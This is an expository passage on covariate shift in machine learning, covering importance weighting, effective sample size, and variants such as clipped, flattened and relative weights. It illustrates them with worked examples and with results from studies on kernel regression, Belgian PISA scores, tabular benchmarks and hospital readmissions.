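The unweighted methods above achieve their rates only with the right amount of smoothing, which often depends on the target. For nearest neighbours in the one-input example, the best k is of order n^(2/(3+γ)). Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a k of about 460 when γ = 0, 100 when γ = 1 and 22 when γ = 3. Where source data are sparse, a large k includes points that are too far away. Kpotufe and Martinet give a version of nearest neighbours that chooses k separately for each query without knowing γ. It may request some target labels, but is unlikely to do so with enough source data.

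In kernel ridge regression, the best λ shrinks as B grows. Where target inputs are B times as common as source inputs, the source data provide only 1/B as many examples as target data would, so λ has the same effect there as λB would with target data. Sparser data need a stronger effective penalty, but not one B times as strong. In the first-derivative example, the best λB grows as B^(2/3), so the best λ falls as B^(−1/3). At B = 8, it is half its value without a shift. For a class with a fixed number of dimensions, such as polynomials of fixed degree, the λ that Ma and colleagues recommend doesn't depend on B.

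The form of the regularisation matters too. Without a shift, choosing the best-fitting function among those with a norm no larger than that of f* also works well. Ma and colleagues construct shifts for which the squared error of this constrained fit is at least of order B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), that error does not fall to zero as n grows, while the error of well-tuned ridge regression falls as n^(−2/9). Ridge regression avoids the problem because the norm of its fit can grow far beyond that of f*. By these formulas, the constrained fit is clearly worse only under severe shifts, when B exceeds about n^(4/7), or roughly 190 for 10,000 examples.

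Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, prove that the best ridge penalty under covariate shift can be negative, which inflates the coefficients. For linear regression on random nonlinear functions of the inputs, however, *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) finds that the best penalties tuned on the source and on the target differ little when the model is overparameterised, meaning that it has enough parameters to fit every training example.

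Target inputs can also guide the shrinkage of individual coefficients. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, consider linear models with very many inputs, where the analyst knows only that the coefficients are not too large. They prove that the best method, up to constants, multiplies the ordinary source estimate by a matrix A that minimises a sum of the form

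> ‖(I − A)ᵀ Sₜ (I − A)‖ + (σ²/n) · tr(Sₜ A Sₛ⁻¹ Aᵀ)

where I is now the identity matrix. The first term is the worst-case bias on the target and the second is the variance. With A = I there is no shrinkage, and the sum reduces to the trace formula. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, had derived an estimator of the same form, which shrinks directions that matter little in the target. Ordinary ridge regression instead shrinks the directions that vary little in the source, even if the target depends on them. Neither of the two optimal estimators puts weights on the training examples. Liu and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent comes close to the optimum for a wide class of shifts without knowing Sₛ or Sₜ, but again only with a suitable step size and momentum.

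An analyst can tune a model for the target without weights. Wang (2023), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Kernel Ridge Regression under Covariate Shift*, splits the labelled source data in two. One half is used to fit candidate models with different penalties, and the other to fit a single model that fills in the missing target labels. The procedure then selects the candidate that best matches these artificial labels, and it attains the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors. It uses the same unlabelled inputs as importance weighting, but uses them to choose the penalty λ. A learner that ignores the shift when fitting the model may thus still need to account for it when choosing how much to smooth.

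### If the relation is completely unknown

Sometimes the second hospital needs only an average over its patients, such as their average risk, not a prediction for each one. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) studies how to estimate the target average of a bounded function f from its values at source inputs. One method fits a model f̂ on the source data and averages its predictions over the target inputs. If f belongs to a kernel class with norm at most M and the density ratios are at most B, estimating the average to within ε takes on the order of (MB/ε)² source examples.

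The standard analysis of kernel mean matching gives the same figure, so it doesn't explain why this weighting method often does better in practice. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) cites a 2012 result by Yu and Szepesvári that unweighted plug-in estimates generally converge more slowly than kernel mean matching. That result is compatible with Adil and Błasiok's figure, which is for a fit that minimises absolute error. Other fits may converge more slowly.

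Weights become essential if f can be any bounded function. Its values at the observed inputs then give no information about its values elsewhere, so no fitted model helps. The analyst must make assumptions about the densities instead. If the logarithm of the density ratio is linear in D known features, Adil and Błasiok show that logistic regression gives adequate weights, provided one discards examples with very large weights. Their bound on the number of samples is of order B⁴D/ε⁸, where B now measures the distance between the two distributions. At that rate, halving the error ε takes 256 times as much data. Knowing something about f, even just that it is smooth, therefore helps a great deal.

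### When the model is only nearly right

All these results assume that the model can represent the true relation exactly, which real models rarely can. Ge and colleagues respond that modern models are so large that they come close. But their proof requires a loss with a single minimum and an invertible information matrix, and large neural networks generally have neither. Ge and colleagues leave these cases to future work.

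It is also hard to check whether a model is well-specified. If the first hospital has almost no patients over 80, we cannot tell from its records whether the true relation is a straight line or a curve that bends upward at 80. The check is weakest at the ages where the density ratio is largest, and the second hospital most needs it there.

In the three-point example, suppose the learner fits a line when the true relation is a line plus a small term c · x². On the target, the unweighted line's approximation error is 0.049c² larger than the weighted line's, but its variance is 0.21σ²/n smaller. Weighting therefore lowers the expected error once n exceeds about 4.4σ²/c², or about 440 examples with σ = 1 and c = 0.1. At that sample size, the true curvature is only one standard error from zero, and reaching the customary two standard errors takes about 1,750 examples. Between these sizes, a test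 will often fail to detect the curvature even though weighting would already improve predictions. If the input x = 2 made up 1% of the source instead of 20%, detecting the same curvature would take about six times as much data.

But the gain from weighting is small. At 1,750 examples, weighting reduces the error on the target by 9%, while adding the x² term reduces it by half. An analyst who suspects a particular kind of misfit does better to model it. When the kind of misfit is unknown, the averaging method of Zhang and colleagues is a possible hedge. They prove that, for a misspecified model, it performs as well in large samples as the best fixed mixture of unweighted, partly weighted and fully weighted fits.

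## How variable weights cost precision

Suppose that 99 patients in a training set each have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50.5. The weights average 1, but that one patient has about half of the total weight. If that patient's outcome is unusually high or low, about half of the deviation carries into the estimate, despite the 99 other records.

The effective sample size puts a number on this loss. If the losses all have the same variance s², their weighted average has variance

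> s² · Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)²

while a plain average of m losses has variance s²/m. Equating the two and solving for m gives

> effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = n / (mean squared weight)

where the last form holds if the weights average 1. For the 100 patients, the mean squared weight is about 26 and the effective sample size is just under 4. In the two-hospital example, the mean square is 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2, which is why 1,000 weighted records were worth about 500.

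In large samples, the mean squared weight depends only on the two input distributions:

> Eₛ[w(X)²] = 1 + Eₛ[(w(X) − 1)²] = 1 + χ²(pₜ‖pₛ)

The last term is the variance of the weights, also called the chi-squared divergence of the target from the source. The logarithm of the mean squared weight is another standard measure of distance, the Rényi divergence of order 2 (D₂). *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) proves that the effective share of the sample converges to exp(−D₂).

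The formula is only a rule of thumb because it ignores how noisy the outcomes are where the weights are large. It does well in the earlier regression example with 20 normally distributed inputs. When the mean of one input moves by one standard deviation, the mean squared weight is 2.7, and the weighted fit needed 2.8 times as much data as the unweighted one. When it moves by two standard deviations, the mean squared weight is 55, and the weighted fit needed 51 times as much data.

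### Many small shifts

Take d independent, normally distributed features with unit variance, and move the mean of each by λ in the target. For a single feature, the weight is w(x) = exp(λx − λ²/2), so

> Eₛ[w(X)²] = exp(−λ²) · Eₛ[exp(2λX)] = exp(−λ²) · exp(2λ²) = exp(λ²)

With independent features, the weights multiply, and so do their mean squares, which gives exp(dλ²). A shift of λ = 0.3 is small, since it moves the average target patient to the 62nd percentile of the source. The table shows the effect of shifting many features by that amount. The last column gives the highest accuracy any classifier could reach when guessing a patient's hospital from the features, if half the patients come from each hospital.

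| Features | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size, from 10,000 | Accuracy at guessing the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 9,100 | 56% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 4,100 | 68% |
| 50 | 90 | 111 | 86% |
| 100 | 8,100 | 1.2 | 93% |

The shift in any single feature looks small, but with 100 features the two populations lie three standard deviations apart. The median source patient then has a weight of 0.011, and the 7% of patients with weights above 1 account for 93% of the total weight.

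An analyst who computes the effective sample size from a sample of 10,000 would typically get around 40 rather than 1.2. Half of the mean squared weight of 8,100 comes from the most extreme one in a billion source patients, and the sample almost certainly contains none of them. The figure of 40 is misleadingly high, because the sample also has almost nobody to represent the fifth of target patients who lie furthest from the source.

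*Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* proves that adding a feature can never raise the population's effective sample size, even if the feature separates the two populations without helping to predict the outcome. In a simulation with the same Gaussian shift, the outcome depended only on the first feature. Even with the true weights and a million training examples, decision trees predicted worse as features were added. Decision trees cope well with irrelevant features, so the paper attributes most of the damage to the weights. Dropping features reverses the effect, but dropping one that matters can break the covariate shift assumption, as leaving out age did in the heart-disease example.

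### A learning bound for weighted training

The mean squared weight also appears in the best-known guarantee for importance weighting, which Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, proved for losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class satisfies

> target loss ≤ weighted training loss + 2^(5/4) · √(Eₛ[w²]) · [(k · log(2en/k) + log(4/δ)) / n]^(3/8)

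Here k is the pseudo-dimension of the class, a measure of its flexibility. With 10,000 examples, k = 10 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.41 without a shift and 0.64 for the 10-feature shift above. For the 50-feature shift it is 3.9, which makes the bound uninformative because no loss exceeds 1.

At a rate of n^(−3/8), halving the added term takes more than six times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of n^(−1/2). The difference comes mostly from how the bound is written. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) traces the exponent to a step that replaces a logarithmic expression with a simple power. Cortes and colleagues also have a tighter version that is harder to read.

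The bound's main advance is that it applies even when the weights have no upper limit. This happens, for example, when the source and target are normal with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.05, and bounds that depend on the largest weight are then useless. But the mean squared weight is only 1.0025, because the huge weights fall on inputs that almost never occur in either population. Weighting is therefore equivalent to losing a quarter of one percent of the sample.

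The mean square of the weights can be infinite. For normal distributions, it is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than 71% of the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit on a two-dimensional classification task in which both populations were mixtures of two normal clusters. When the source clusters were 0.75 times as wide as the target clusters, weighted training succeeded fairly quickly. When they were 0.3 times as wide, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

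A lower bound in the same paper confirms that the error depends on the weights' variance. If the weights are bounded and the class contains a model that is always wrong, then with probability at least 0.1%, the weighted loss of some model differs from its target loss by at least √((Eₛ[w²] − 1)/(4n)). This result is weaker than it may sound, because a learner is unlikely to choose a model that is always wrong.

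Neither bound compares weighted with unweighted training. Both assume known weights, and the upper bound allows for the worst case, in which the loss is high where the weights are large. A learner whose model fits well there can do much better than the bound. The results explain how weighting can fail, but a large mean squared weight doesn't prove that it will.

### Flattened, clipped and relative weights

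An analyst can replace w(x) with another weight function u(x). Cortes and colleagues show that this adds a bias of at most Eₛ|w(X) − u(X)|, and that the sampling-error term then depends on the mean square of u. Three choices of u are common.

- **Flattened weights** are the partial weights w(x)ᵃ from earlier. In the Gaussian example, w(x)ᵃ is proportional to the exact importance weight for a target whose means have moved by aλ instead of λ. With a = ½, the learner thus trains for a population halfway between the two hospitals.
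- **Clipped weights** have a cap c, as before. Weights below the cap stay correct relative to each other, and the bias comes from giving too little influence to the inputs that are most typical of the target.
- **Relative weights** compare the target with a mixture of both populations: pₜ(x) / [(1 − α) · pₛ(x) + α · pₜ(x)], which equals w / (αw + 1 − α). They never exceed 1/α. Where the source is much denser than the target, they are nearly proportional to w, and where the target is much denser, they level off, so they act like a cap without a sharp corner.

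The next table shows the results of each method on the 50-feature example. The mean squares are calculated after rescaling the weights to average 1. The last column shows how far the average of the weighted source sample moves towards the target's average.

| Weights | Mean squared weight | Effective sample size, from 10,000 | Share of the shift corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 10,000 | 0% |
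| Flattened, a = ½ | 3.1 | 3,200 | 50% |
| Relative, α = 0.1 | 5.4 | 1,800 | 70% |
| Clipped at 10 | 7.2 | 1,400 | 76% |
| Full | 90 | 111 | 100% |

The last quarter of the correction reduces precision by far the most. Flattening, which raises the weights to a power, is less efficient here than the other two methods, since correcting 76% of the shift this way would give a mean square weight of about 14. But the population's average isn't all that matters, because flattening keeps the normal shape of the inputs while the other methods distort it, and a misspecified model may be sensitive to that distortion.

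Kimura and Hino note that an analyst can estimate relative weights directly, whereas the other methods first compute the unstable ratio w(x) and then stabilize it. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011), which introduced the method, proves that a divergence based on relative ratios is easier to estimate than one based on plain ratios.

The evidence for clipping is mixed. In the task with source clusters 0.75 times as wide, Cortes and colleagues saw no change from capping weights until they capped the largest 1%, which made the predictions worse. They expect a cap to help less when large weights are correct than when they come from estimation error. For the birth-weight data, Zhang and colleagues capped the estimated weights at their 90th percentile. With 50 training births, this lowered the excess error only from 0.01423 to 0.01421 kg².

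Cortes and colleagues had more success with a coarser version of the weights. They sorted the source examples into groups by weight and gave each example its group's average weight. This method ranges from unweighted training, when there is only one group, to full weighting, when each example has its own group. When they chose the number of groups by cross-validation, the error fell faster than with full weights.

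*Stratified Learning* (2021) also uses groups but drops the weights. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues estimate the probability that an example comes from the source, divide both samples into five groups by that probability, and train a separate model in each group. If the estimated probability for a patient falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the importance weight rises from 49 to 99 (with pools of equal size), but the patient usually stays in the same group. Bias comes from the mismatch left within each group. When the group most typical of the target contains too few labelled examples, they add some from neighbouring groups, which brings back part of the shift. On a benchmark for classifying supernovae, where brighter objects are more likely to have labels, the method ranked a random supernova of the wanted type above a random one of another type 95.8% of the time, the best result reported on that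 dataset.

### Averaging over powers

No power is best for every problem. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, with a straight line fitted to 50 noisy points on a curve and with known weights, the best power lay strictly between 0 and 1. Their large-sample formula shows what it depends on. For power a, the covariance of the estimated coefficients is approximately

> (1/n) · A⁻¹ (B + C) A⁻¹
>
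> A = Eₛ[w(X)ᵃ · X Xᵀ]
>
> B = Eₛ[w(X)²ᵃ · b(X)² · X Xᵀ]
>
> C = σ² · Eₛ[w(X)²ᵃ · X Xᵀ]

where b(x) is the error at x of the line to which the estimate converges. C comes from noise in the outcomes and B from misspecification, since a wrong model's errors vary from one input to the next and so act like extra noise. Large weights amplify both, so an analyst who weights to correct for misspecification pays twice for it.

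The best power depends on the noise and the misfit, which the analyst doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues avoid choosing one. They fit the model with the powers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and mix the eleven sets of coefficients in the proportions that minimise the sum of two terms:

1. The average squared difference, over the target inputs, between the mixture's predictions and those of the fully weighted fit. The fully weighted fit serves as the reference because it is nearly unbiased for the target.
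2. A penalty φ times the estimated covariance between the noise in those two sets of predictions. Without it, the fully weighted fit would always win, since its distance from itself is zero.

With φ = 2, the sum estimates the error on the target almost without bias, up to a constant. For a well-specified model, no mixture can beat the unweighted fit, so the procedure should select that fit. Zhang and colleagues prove that it does if φ grows with the sample, for example as log n, but their proof does not cover a fixed φ of 2. In simulations with a correct linear model, the unweighted fit's share of the mixture rose towards 1 as the number of examples grew from 25 to 1,600, but more slowly under stronger shifts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger shifts make the fully weighted fit too unstable to be a good reference.

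The effective sample size helps explain their results for misspecified models. In the simulation with six inputs, the milder of the two shifts has a mean squared weight of 6.9. Fifty source examples therefore have an effective sample size of about seven, and the model has seven coefficients to estimate. Unweighted least squares did well in small, noisy samples partly because the effective sample size for weighted least squares was so small.

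On the birth-weight data, averaging with φ = log n had an excess error of 0.0103 kg² with 50 training births, compared with 0.0112 for the unweighted fit. This is equivalent to removing an independent error of about 29 grams from each prediction. Choosing a single power worked less well. The excess error was 0.0110 with importance-weighted cross-validation and 0.0127 with Shimodaira's information criterion, which is worse than not weighting. With 200 births, the figures were 0.0005 for averaging, 0.0007 for both ways of choosing a power, and 0.0009 for the unweighted fit. A small sample thus makes it hard to learn how much weighting to use, and also increases the precision lost by weighting.

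### Estimating weights that have no upper limit

The theory behind the averaging method assumes that the weights are bounded and that the error in estimating them is negligible. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, drop both assumptions. Kernel methods of the usual kind can only produce bounded functions, so they cannot match an unbounded ratio directly. The paper's solution has three steps:

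1. Estimate the relative weight r(x) = w / (αw + 1 − α), which never exceeds 1/α.
2. Clip the estimate at the value that corresponds to w = D, where D grows with the sample.
3. Convert the result back into an ordinary weight, w = (1 − α) · r / (1 − αr).

Here the relative weight r is only an intermediate step in estimating the ordinary weight, so the bias it would cause as a training weight disappears as the samples grow. But converting r to the ordinary weight magnifies errors in the largest weights. With α = ½, weights of 50 and 100 correspond to r = 1.96 and r = 1.98, so a 1% error in r can double the weight.

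The method therefore needs a lot of unlabelled data. For kernel ridge regression and related methods, Liu and colleagues show that the final predictions converge nearly as fast as with known weights if all moments of the weights are finite and the number of unlabelled inputs from each population grows fast enough. For the roughest relative weights their theory allows, that number must grow as the square of the number of labels. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled patients would require a million unlabelled ones from each hospital. For smoother relative weights, the exponent falls from 2 towards 1. Hospitals may have such records, since unlabelled data are usually easy to obtain.

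The constants may matter more than the rates. The bound on the error of the estimated weights shrinks only if the weights have a finite moment of order m above 4, and it contains the square root of that moment. With m = 8, the bound shrinks at half the best rate, and the square root of the moment is about 300,000 in the Gaussian example with only 10 features. Liu and colleagues also assume that the kernel class contains the true relation, which is the case where weights help least, and they leave the misspecified case open.

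## When the shift is mild

A shift can be mild in three ways. It can be small, as when the second hospital's patients are a year older on average and the inputs barely change. It can be harmless, as when the second hospital treats far more women, which changes the inputs a lot, but the same model fits best for any mix of men and women. Or it can make the second hospital an easier target, as when most of its patients are young and healthy and the model may predict better there than at the first. Researchers often call a shift mild without specifying which of these they mean, but weighting has different effects in each.

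### What weighting gains and costs

In the original three-point example, where a straight line approximates y = x² and the source probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, known importance weights lower the approximation error by 0.0490 and raise the error from noise by 0.214σ²/n. Weighting therefore pays above about 4.4σ² examples, or 440 with a noise variance of 100. (The line's own misfit also adds a little sampling error, but at this noise level it changes the cost by only about 1%.)

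Suppose the target probabilities are now 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, so that only a quarter as much probability moves from 0 to 2. The gain falls to 0.0035 and the added variance to 0.0154σ²/n. Both are about a fourteenth of what they were, so the threshold for n is still 4.4σ². The table also includes an easier target and a harmless shift, in which x keeps its source distribution but the share of patients with a feature unrelated to x and y rises from 50% to 90%.

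| Target | Unweighted line's approximation error | Variance of the weights | Gain from weighting | Cost, in multiples of σ²/n | Weighting pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | 0.278 | 0.30 | 0.0490 | 0.214 | 4.4σ² |
| Small shift (0.35, 0.4, 0.25) | 0.241 | 0.019 | 0.0035 | 0.0154 | 4.4σ² |
| Easier target (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.180 | 0.175 | 0.0196 | 0.0857 | 4.4σ² |
| Harmless shift | 0.229 | 0.64 | 0 | 1.28 | never |

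The gain from weighting is the average squared distance between the source's best line and the target's. For small shifts, halving the shift halves that distance and so quarters the gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a correct linear model, the extra error of any weighted fit equals the average squared difference that noise creates between its predictions and those of the unweighted fit. That difference is zero with equal weights and grows in proportion to how far the weights are from equal, so the extra error also shrinks with the square of the shift.

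In the three-point example, the thresholds agree exactly. The weighted and unweighted lines differ by a multiple of the observed curvature, ȳ₀ − 2ȳ₁ + ȳ₂, where ȳ₀, ȳ₁ and ȳ₂ are the average outcomes at the three inputs. The target determines only the size of the multiple. The true curvature is 2, and noise adds an error with variance 17.5σ²/n. Weighting therefore helps if the true curvature is larger than the typical error in the observed curvature, whatever the target. In models with more inputs, the threshold can depend on the direction of the shift, but making a shift smaller in the same direction still changes the threshold little.

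When the weights are known, a small shift makes the choice of method less important but doesn't favour either one. Weighting can remove at most 1.5% of the unweighted line's approximation error in the second row, compared with 18% in the first.

Weighting can still help when a model has a lower error on the target than on the training distribution. The unweighted line has an error of 0.229 on the training distribution and 0.180 on the easier target, but weighting would reduce the error on that target further, to 0.160.

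Under the harmless shift, weighting only reduces precision. Patients with the irrelevant feature get a weight of 1.8 and the others get 0.2, which reduces the effective sample size by 39%. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* analyses a model in which weights can be based on a learned summary of the inputs that keeps only the relevant one. In that model, these weights avoid the loss of precision and still correct for a shift in the relevant input, but the learner must first find the summary.

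### When the weights must be estimated

A hospital rarely knows the true weights. In the three-point example, it could estimate each input's weight by dividing that input's share of the target records by its share of the source records. With n records from each population, chance differences between the samples give the estimated weights a variance of about 4/n, even if the populations are identical. For n = 440, this is 0.009. That is small compared with the true weights' variance of 0.30 for the original target, but it is about half their variance of 0.019 for the small shift.

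This chance variation doesn't shrink with the shift, and it amplifies the noise in the outcomes just as true variation does. If we include the approximate error it adds in the earlier calculation, with a noise variance of 100, the threshold for the original target rises only from 440 to about 455 examples. It rises to roughly 600 for the small shift, and to roughly 1,800 for a still smaller one with target probabilities of 0.39, 0.4 and 0.21. Errors in the weights therefore favour the unweighted learner when the inputs have hardly moved, although the small size of the shift alone does not.

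The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose the hospital estimates the weights with a logistic regression on d features, using nₛ source records and nₜ target records. If the populations are identical, standard large-sample theory gives

> variance of the estimated log-weights ≈ d · (1/nₛ + 1/nₜ)

With 20 features, 200 source records and 1,000 target records, estimation error gives the weights a variance of 0.12. The true weights would vary that much if the mean of one normally distributed feature shifted by about a third of a standard deviation. If it shifted by only a tenth, the true weights would have a variance of 0.01, and most of the variation in the estimated weights would be error.

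This may partly explain why full weighting did badly on the birth-weight data of Zhang and colleagues, which also have 20 characteristics and 1,000 unlabelled target births. But weight estimation is not always the main problem. Zhang and colleagues reached broadly similar conclusions when they repeated their simulations with the true density ratio. Those simulations had strong shifts, where weighting has substantial drawbacks even if the weights are exact.

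Some errors in the weights can help. If the first hospital's sample contains a smaller share of 80-year-olds than its population, estimated weights make up for the shortfall, which the true weights do not. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives a condition for this benefit in conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration examples to set the width of a range around each prediction. In a model with bounded weights, reusing the calibration examples to estimate the weights gives a lower variance than using the true weights if the number of unlabelled target inputs exceeds a certain multiple of the number of calibration examples. A hospital with very many unlabelled records may therefore lose less from estimation than the thresholds above suggest.

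### Simulated data and Belgian pupils

*Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues, 2025) compares weighted and unweighted training at three levels of covariate shift. It uses BART (Bayesian additive regression trees), which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and uses prior distributions to keep each tree simple. The weighted version divides each example's assumed noise variance by its weight, so the model fits heavily weighted outcomes more closely.

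Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues simulated data with four inputs from two quite different populations. One input, for example, had a mean of 5 in the first population and 9 in the second, with a standard deviation of 3 in both. All 150 test examples came from the second population. They drew 100, 50 or none of the 200 training examples from that population too, and simulated 40 datasets for each case. Unweighted BART had the lower average error when 100 or 50 training examples came from the second population, and weighted BART had the lower average error when none did.

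The unweighted model probably won twice because weighting had little to offer. The trees could already learn what to predict for typical target inputs from the target examples in the training set, so a moderate loss of precision and some error in the weights were enough to make the weighted model worse. Very large true weights can't explain the result. If half of the training distribution is the target distribution, no true weight exceeds 2, and if a quarter is, none exceeds 4, so the effective sample sizes are at least 100 and 50.

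The weighted model's win is more surprising. When the training set contains no target examples, one input's standard deviation in the source is a third of its target value, which makes the mean squared weight infinite. BART could also represent the true outcome function well, because Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues had generated it by fitting BART to target data. A plausible explanation is that, with only 200 examples, BART's priors favouring simple trees keep it from fitting the function well everywhere, so it behaves like a misspecified model. The estimated weights were probably also much less extreme than the true ones.

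In the same paper, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues apply the method to Belgian pupils in the OECD's 2015 PISA tests. Only Flanders had tested financial literacy, and they wanted to predict the missing scores in Wallonia. Because both regions had tested maths and reading, they could check the method on those subjects. They trained BART on Flemish pupils, predicted the scores of Walloon pupils, and compared the results with those of a model trained on Walloon pupils. The table shows root mean squared errors in PISA points. For the weighted model, it gives the best result from three sets of weighting variables.

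| Training | Maths | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish pupils, unweighted | 51.6 | 52.1 |
| Flemish pupils, weighted | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| Walloon pupils | 43.4 | 47.6 |

Weighting hurt the reading predictions far more than the maths predictions. The effect was equivalent to adding an independent error of about 9 points to each maths prediction and 25 points to each reading prediction.

Weighting barely changed the average predicted score for financial literacy in Wallonia, which was 517 without weights and 518 with them. But the lowest predicted score fell from 159 to 58, which matters because one purpose of the exercise was to find pupils who need help.

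The covariate shift between Flanders and Wallonia does not appear small. In Flanders 24% of pupils had repeated a year, compared with 42% in Wallonia, and the average share of disadvantaged pupils in a school was 20%, compared with 33%. The model that estimated the weights gave many Flemish pupils a probability close to 1 of being Flemish, so their weights were close to zero. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues blame these extreme weights for the weighted model's poor results. Yet they infer that the shift was limited because the two models differed little, although they call it moderate in an appendix. They also cite, as evidence of good overlap, a two-dimensional map of the inputs in which the two regions do not form separate clusters, but such a map can easily hide differences that a classifier finds among more than 30 inputs.

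The Walloon-trained model gives a further reason to doubt that the shift was mild. In maths, its advantage over the unweighted Flemish model is equivalent to removing an independent error of about 28 points, and the OECD treats 40 points as a full year of schooling. The Flemish model also had more pupils to train on, 5,675 against 3,976. If the relation between pupils' characteristics and their scores were the same in both regions, a flexible model trained on thousands of Flemish pupils should come closer to the Walloon model, at least where the two regions overlap. The Flemish model also tended to overpredict Walloon pupils' maths scores. A difference in that relation between the regions would explain both findings, and input weights cannot correct it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unweighted BART was the better choice here, but it gives little reason to think the shift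 was mild.

### Sorting shifts by the damage they do

Severity can also be defined by how much a model's error changes between source and target. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, used this definition in a much larger comparison. They created 292 covariate shifts from three tabular datasets on income, credit and health. For each shift, they split a dataset into two groups by a single feature, for example at its median. The source contained one group and a random 10% of the other, and the target contained the remaining 90%. Since the feature remained an input, P(Y|X) should be about the same in source and target.

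For each shift, they trained a gradient boosting model on source data, then improved it by adding trees fitted to a separate set of labelled source examples with various weights. Their own method, entropic projection, divides each input and the model's prediction into ten bins. Among the weights that match the target's share in every bin, it chooses those closest to equal. They compared it with weights from a source-versus-target classifier and with two controls, equal weights and training on labelled target examples. The table shows the average percentage improvement over the original model.

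| Target error minus source error | Equal weights | Classifier weights | Entropic projection | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.149 to −0.075 | 14.0 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| −0.075 to 0 | 12.1 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 0 to 0.106 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 11.9 |
| 0.106 to 0.211 | 24.2 | 24.7 | 24.5 | 26.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the additional training, since training with equal weights produced nearly all of it. In the first two rows, the target was easier than the source, and even training on target labels did no better than training on unweighted source data. In the last two rows, target labels beat equal weights by 2.7 and 2.4 points. Entropic projection gained about half of that advantage in the third row and about an eighth in the fourth. Amoukou and colleagues give no error bars because one full evaluation took about a week per method. Differences of a few tenths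 of a point therefore mean little.

The inputs shifted a lot in every row. With a split at the median, only one source example in eleven belongs to the target's group. The exact weights are therefore 11 for those examples and 0 for the rest, so using them discards ten elevenths of the source data. Equal weights still did well because the original model was already accurate, or nearly so, for the target's group.

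Amoukou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a linear model, which was too simple for the data. Equal weights now improved the model by at most 4.4%, and made it 0.5% worse for the most damaging shifts. Entropic projection improved it by 25% to 57%. Weighting also helped greatly when the target was easier than the source, as with the easier target in the three-point example.

The direction of this contrast agrees with Shimodaira's theory, but the gains are suspiciously large. Training on target labels improved the linear model by 33% in the easiest group of shifts, improved it by 1% and 6% in two of the others, and made it 8% worse in the last. Importance weights are supposed to make source data stand in for labelled target data, so they shouldn't produce gains several times larger than training on target labels does. Some of the gain probably has another cause, such as the way the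 correction changed the model's predicted probabilities.

These results depend heavily on starting from an unweighted model. When Amoukou and colleagues trained new boosting models from scratch on the weighted examples, average performance was between 28% and 82% worse than the original model's, depending on the weights and the group of shifts. When they trained new models with equal weights, average performance stayed within 2% of the original's. Apparently, the small sample that remains after weighting is enough to correct a good model but too small to train a new one.

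How much target labels improve a model can also help identify the kind of shift. In another set of experiments, Amoukou and colleagues changed the share of positive outcomes as well as the inputs, which changes P(Y|X). Target labels improved the boosting model by 37% to 50%, compared with 4% to 17% for equal weights and 6% to 18% for entropic projection. A large advantage for target labels, like the one in the Belgian maths scores, therefore suggests that more than the inputs may have changed.

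### Hospital readmissions and drug compounds

Two other comparisons found no benefit from weighting, although the inputs had clearly shifted in both. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied about 50,000 stays at four hospitals of one health system in the Boston area. They used age, sex, race, four groups of diagnoses and length of stay to predict whether a patient would return within 30 days. To keep the amount of training data equal across hospitals, they trained each model on 1,053 stays and repeated this 100 times with different subsamples.

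Models tested at the hospital that supplied their training data averaged an F₁-score of 0.661, while models tested at another hospital averaged 0.616. The F₁-score combines the share of flagged patients who return with the share of returning patients whom the model flags. Ren and colleagues then weighted the training patients to resemble those of the other hospital, using logistic regression to estimate the weights. Almost none of the scores improved substantially, whether the model was a logistic regression or a random forest.

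The patients differed clearly between hospitals, with an average age of 35 at McLean Hospital, a psychiatric hospital, and 46 at Massachusetts General Hospital. But the estimated effects of the inputs differed too. Ten more days in hospital was associated with an estimated 17% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and 10% to 14% higher odds at two of the other hospitals.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the true relation at Massachusetts General may be U-shaped, with most of its stays on the falling side. If all the hospitals shared such a curve, a straight-line effect could change sign under pure covariate shift, but then weighting the logistic regression should have helped, and it didn't. Anxiety is a yes-or-no input, so a curve can't explain its result either. An anxiety diagnosis went with 37% lower odds of readmission at Massachusetts General and 10% higher odds at McLean.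 Interactions between inputs could still reconcile these figures with covariate shift, but it is at least as likely that the relation itself differs between the hospitals, which Ren and colleagues also consider probable.

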